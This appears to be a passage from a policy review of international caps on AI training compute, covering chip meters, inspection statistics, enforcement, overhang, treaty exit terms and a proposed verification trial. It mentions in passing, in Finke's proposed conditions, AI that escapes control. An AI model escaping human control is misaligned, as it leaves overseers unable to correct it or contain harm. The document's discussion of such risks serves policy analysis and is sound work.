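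These methods suit a high cap much better than a low one. Training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over half of MIRI's limit, and drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, less than many ordinary factories use. No published study has measured how often power monitoring misclassifies other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

### Checking what the chips do

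Programs can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises the work. Even at 95 percent accuracy, they would raise many false alarms if training runs were rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs, and a program is equally accurate on both kinds, it will correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs.

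A meter on the chip itself would be more direct. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs:

1. Thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip each stop working when an allowance of computation runs out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.
2. A single supervising processor sits between the chip and the outside world, in a sealed case that destroys its secret keys if somebody opens it.
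3. Regulators adapt the counters that an H100 already contains. This is the cheapest design and the weakest, because Nvidia built the counters for finding faults and not for resisting the chip's owner.

Nobody has manufactured either of the first two and tested it against physical attack. Development would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another 4 years.

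The meters don't have to be unbreakable. A state with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but doing this to thousands would be very expensive and leave traces. If a state had altered 1 percent of its chips, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Nuclear inspections work on a similar principle.

Experts disagree widely about whether rival states could ever rely on such hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. It also lists simpler options. Inspectors could attach sealed meters to existing chips to record their power use and the traffic between them, although the meters would not show what the chips were calculating. Rival states could also build and guard neutral data centres together.

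Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors permanent physical access to the chips, rather than wait for better hardware. If states still didn't trust each other, Barnett notes, they could disconnect their chips and let their rivals confirm that no power was reaching them. This would be very easy to check, but everyone would also lose the use of existing AI.

### Restricting research and answering violations

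The table's research row is empty because the taxonomy covers only hardware, which can't detect research done on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies instead. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence that someone had broken the rules.

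In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, is fairly optimistic about such bans within one country, because governments already outlaw some kinds of biological and chemical research. He is much less optimistic about confirming that a rival government has no secret programme, and he thinks surveillance thorough enough to do that would itself be frightening. Restrictions on people would also lose most of their value once AI could do the research.

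This gap limits how long a cap could last, since better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Carlsmith assumes that this amount halves every eight months. A secret project with 10 percent of a leader's compute would then catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower than this, because the project would be working in secret and with less compute for experiments. He concludes that a broad coalition could enforce a pause for at least a few years, but that enforcing one for decades would be much harder.

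When inspectors find a violation, governments can already cut off cloud customers and stop chip exports. A future chip could drop to 1 percent of its normal speed when its licence expired, and Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Against a state, Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and then, if necessary, disrupt the project by other means. Barnett accepts that this might include military force in extreme cases. Carlsmith suggests building approved data centres where rivals could easily destroy them if the agreement broke down. Attacking a data centre would risk a war between major powers, so this part of enforcement could itself cause a catastrophe.

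### The closing window

Barnett's *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, describes 15 ways governments could become unable to restrain AI later, even if they want to. These involve failures to track chips, the erosion of training limits, the creation of dangerous models, or politics.

| How easily governments could recover | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections |
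| Difficult | 6 | Untracked chips spread; developers learn to train across many small sites; society comes to depend on AI |
| Almost impossible | 5 | Methods keep improving; somebody trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

Many of these problems make one another worse. For example, each improvement in training methods makes untracked chips more dangerous, because fewer chips are then needed to train a given model.

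Barnett gives no date for the window to close and argues that nobody could recognise the point of no return in advance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives dates for one part of the problem. Governments can insist on new features in chips only while a few firms make nearly all the advanced ones, and the paper suggests that this influence could fade between about 2032 and 2036. If development had started in April 2026, metered chips would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Depending on which dates hold, the chips could arrive anywhere from about two years too late to more than four years early. The dates are one researcher's judgement and could easily be wrong by more than the difference between them.

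The argument that nobody can see the deadline makes action equally urgent every year, which is a weakness. Barnett responds that the first steps are a small burden compared with a halt: tracking chips, making developers report what their models can do, funding research on monitoring, and talking to China. These steps seem worthwhile even to someone who doubts that a cap will ever be necessary. However, the export controls he favours on chipmaking equipment, intended to keep production concentrated, might backfire. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theory study which found that very strict controls can push a rival to develop its own industry sooner.

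### States that do not join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect that the United States and China together could get nearly every other country to join by offering security and access to AI, or by imposing sanctions.

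People often describe the competition between the two as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that it may not be one. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first runs a 50 percent risk of human extinction, its rival would run a 60 percent risk, and the risk is 10 percent if both hold back. Suppose that the country values a future it leads at 100, a shared future at 60, a future its rival leads at 20, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that each side has an even chance of winning a race. The country can then expect:

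| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 54 | 8 |
| **Race** | 50 | 29 |

Each country does best by copying the other, so two that trusted each other would both hold back. But this depends heavily on the numbers. If a country valued a shared future at 50, holding back would be worth only 45 and it would race regardless. It would also race if it thought its own project carried only a 10 percent risk of extinction, because racing against a rival that held back would then be worth 90. A government that considers the danger small would therefore race even if good inspections showed that its rival was holding back.

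### Power, privacy and delay

Whoever can switch off the world's chips has power over every economy that uses them. At present that would mostly be the United States, and countries that import their chips would have good reason to object. One proposal would require a majority of a named group of governments to approve each important decision, but nobody has worked out the details.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This worry is serious but applies only if the builders can control the superintelligence, which MIRI thinks is unlikely.

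Carlsmith is more concerned about how an agreement would allow development to resume. An aviation regulator can approve aircraft without building any, and a national AI regulator could work the same way, but no neutral body of this kind exists between the United States and China. An American company asking for approval would have to show its methods to inspectors who might pass them to China. The two countries could avoid this by sharing everything or by merging their work into one project, but a single project would concentrate power even further.

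Monitoring also shows the authorities what people do with their computers, and the methods that best protect privacy give inspectors less certainty. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research. They suggest narrow powers, public reporting and control by several countries as safeguards. Even with these safeguards, a lower cap would require the authorities to monitor more people.

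How much people would lose from a delay depends on what safe superintelligence could do. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 model by Bostrom in which it would greatly extend human life. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, so a five-year delay would give someone alive today a nearly 4 percent chance of dying before the benefits arrived. On this view, the delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than 4 percentage points.

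Someone who cares mainly about future generations would weigh the delay against other threats to civilisation. Carlsmith puts these at about 0.1 percent a year, so a five-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by about half a percentage point. He thinks a few years of safety research would easily meet both standards, but a few decades might not. A 20-year halt would have to reduce the risk by about 14 points to benefit people alive today. The MIRI draft would preserve some of AI's benefits by keeping existing models in use and allowing narrow systems for purposes such as medicine.

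### The jump when a cap ends

The overhang objection to a cap on training is that factories could keep making chips and researchers could keep improving their methods while the cap was in force. When it ended, developers could use all of this progress at once, and society would have little time to adjust.

The size of the jump would depend on what else the agreement limits. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the compute available for AI would grow tenfold in two years. Suppose that growth continued through a five-year cap, while methods became three times as efficient each year. The table shows the effective compute that the first unrestricted training run could use, as a multiple of what the largest run before the cap used.

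| | Research continues | Research stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip production continues** | 77,000 | 320 |
| **Chip production stops** | 240 | 1 |

The objection is therefore strong against a cap that limits only training. Even then, developers would end up no further ahead than without a cap, and probably less far ahead, since companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them. People would also have had five more years for safety research, although only on smaller models.

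The MIRI draft restricts research but allows factories to keep making chips under supervision, so most of the overhang in chips would remain. The draft accepts the related danger that a country leaving the agreement could quickly turn its chips to forbidden training. According to the draft, rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories.

Al Ramiah and colleagues include limits on chip production in their plan. Barnett and colleagues describe a complete moratorium on production. Rivals could check compliance from satellite images and electricity use because there are only dozens of advanced chip factories. They suggest that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or research. This looks optimistic, because if methods continued to become three times as efficient each year, existing chips could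 do 59,000 times as much after ten years. A moratorium on chip production alone could delay dangerous AI for decades only if research slowed sharply without new hardware, or if dangerous AI needed far more compute than anyone uses today.

### How a cap could end

Governments can reduce the jump by raising a cap in steps, but they have to agree on when to take each step. Finke examined the terms of eight earlier agreements, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer. None defined what success would allow the agreement to end. Most set out only how a dissatisfied member could leave.

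Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a cap. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety and in society's readiness is a much better guide, but governments would find it harder to agree that it had happened. A period without AI accidents is less informative than it sounds, because models under a cap might be safe when larger ones are not.

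Finke therefore recommends a compromise:

1. The cap lasts five years, and a new organisation uses that time to work out the conditions for relaxing it. These must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society.
2. If the members can't agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the cap by two years or end it.
3. A member can leave because of extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre.

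This is easier for governments to accept than an indefinite halt, but the agreement could end after seven years, and the chips needed to verify it might take eight to become widespread. Finke also acknowledges that developers who expected the cap to expire could spend the time preparing, which would make the overhang worse. The right to leave a treaty has caused a dispute before. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise the withdrawal.

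Carlsmith would prefer an arrangement with no single end date. Developers would need approval for each new level of capability, and regulators would consider how quickly unapproved projects were catching up. This would fit actual conditions better than a timetable, but rival governments would have to keep agreeing to it.

### Data-centre moratoria

A ban on building data centres limits the growth of computing power without forbidding any particular model, so it resembles a limit on chip production more than a compute cap. If nobody built another data centre, the chips that OpenAI had in December 2025 could still perform 10^27 operations in about 17 days, running at 40 percent of peak speed. A ban in one country might also send new chips abroad or to smaller sites, where inspectors would find them harder to count.

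The reasons for such bans also vary. Senator Sanders said the national moratorium he called for in December 2025 would give democracy a chance to catch up and spread the technology's benefits beyond the richest 1 percent. Those aims overlap with AI safety but are much broader. His September 2026 bill with Representative Casar, by contrast, is plainly about safety. Texas's August 2026 pause concerned the power grid. It might slow some AI projects, but people can support it without having any opinion about the dangers of AI.

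### A trial of verification

Governments could test much of this before signing anything. Two of them, or at first two independent teams, could fit a data centre of 1,000 H100s with sealed power and traffic meters. The owner would run ordinary work for three months and hide 30 one-day stretches of forbidden training in it. Inspectors would try to find the hidden training, first from the meters alone and then with physical access too. A third team would see how many of the owner's secrets it could learn from the inspectors' records. Buying the chips would cost about $31 million at MIRI's 2025 price, and renting them for three months would cost about $3 million at the hourly rate that MIRI's estimates imply. Neither figure includes the meters or the staff.

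If the inspectors caught all 30, they could be 95 percent confident of catching at least nine in ten similar attempts. Showing that they could catch 99 in 100 would take about 300 attempts. They should repeat the trial with a much larger cluster, and separately try to find a known number of chips hidden in a region.

If inspectors could catch violations with 1,000 chips, with few false alarms and few leaked secrets, that would show they could enforce even MIRI's low limit at declared sites. If they succeeded only with the larger cluster, a cap near Aguirre's level might be enforceable, but not one at 10^24 FLOP. If they could catch violations only by learning the owner's secrets, rivals would probably accept only jointly run data centres.

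The ability to detect secret research needs a separate test. A few members of a large group of volunteer researchers could secretly work on a forbidden topic for a year while interviewers tried to identify them. If the interviewers did no better than chance, governments would have to assume that secret research was continuing, and a cap would work only until better methods made dangerous AI possible within it.
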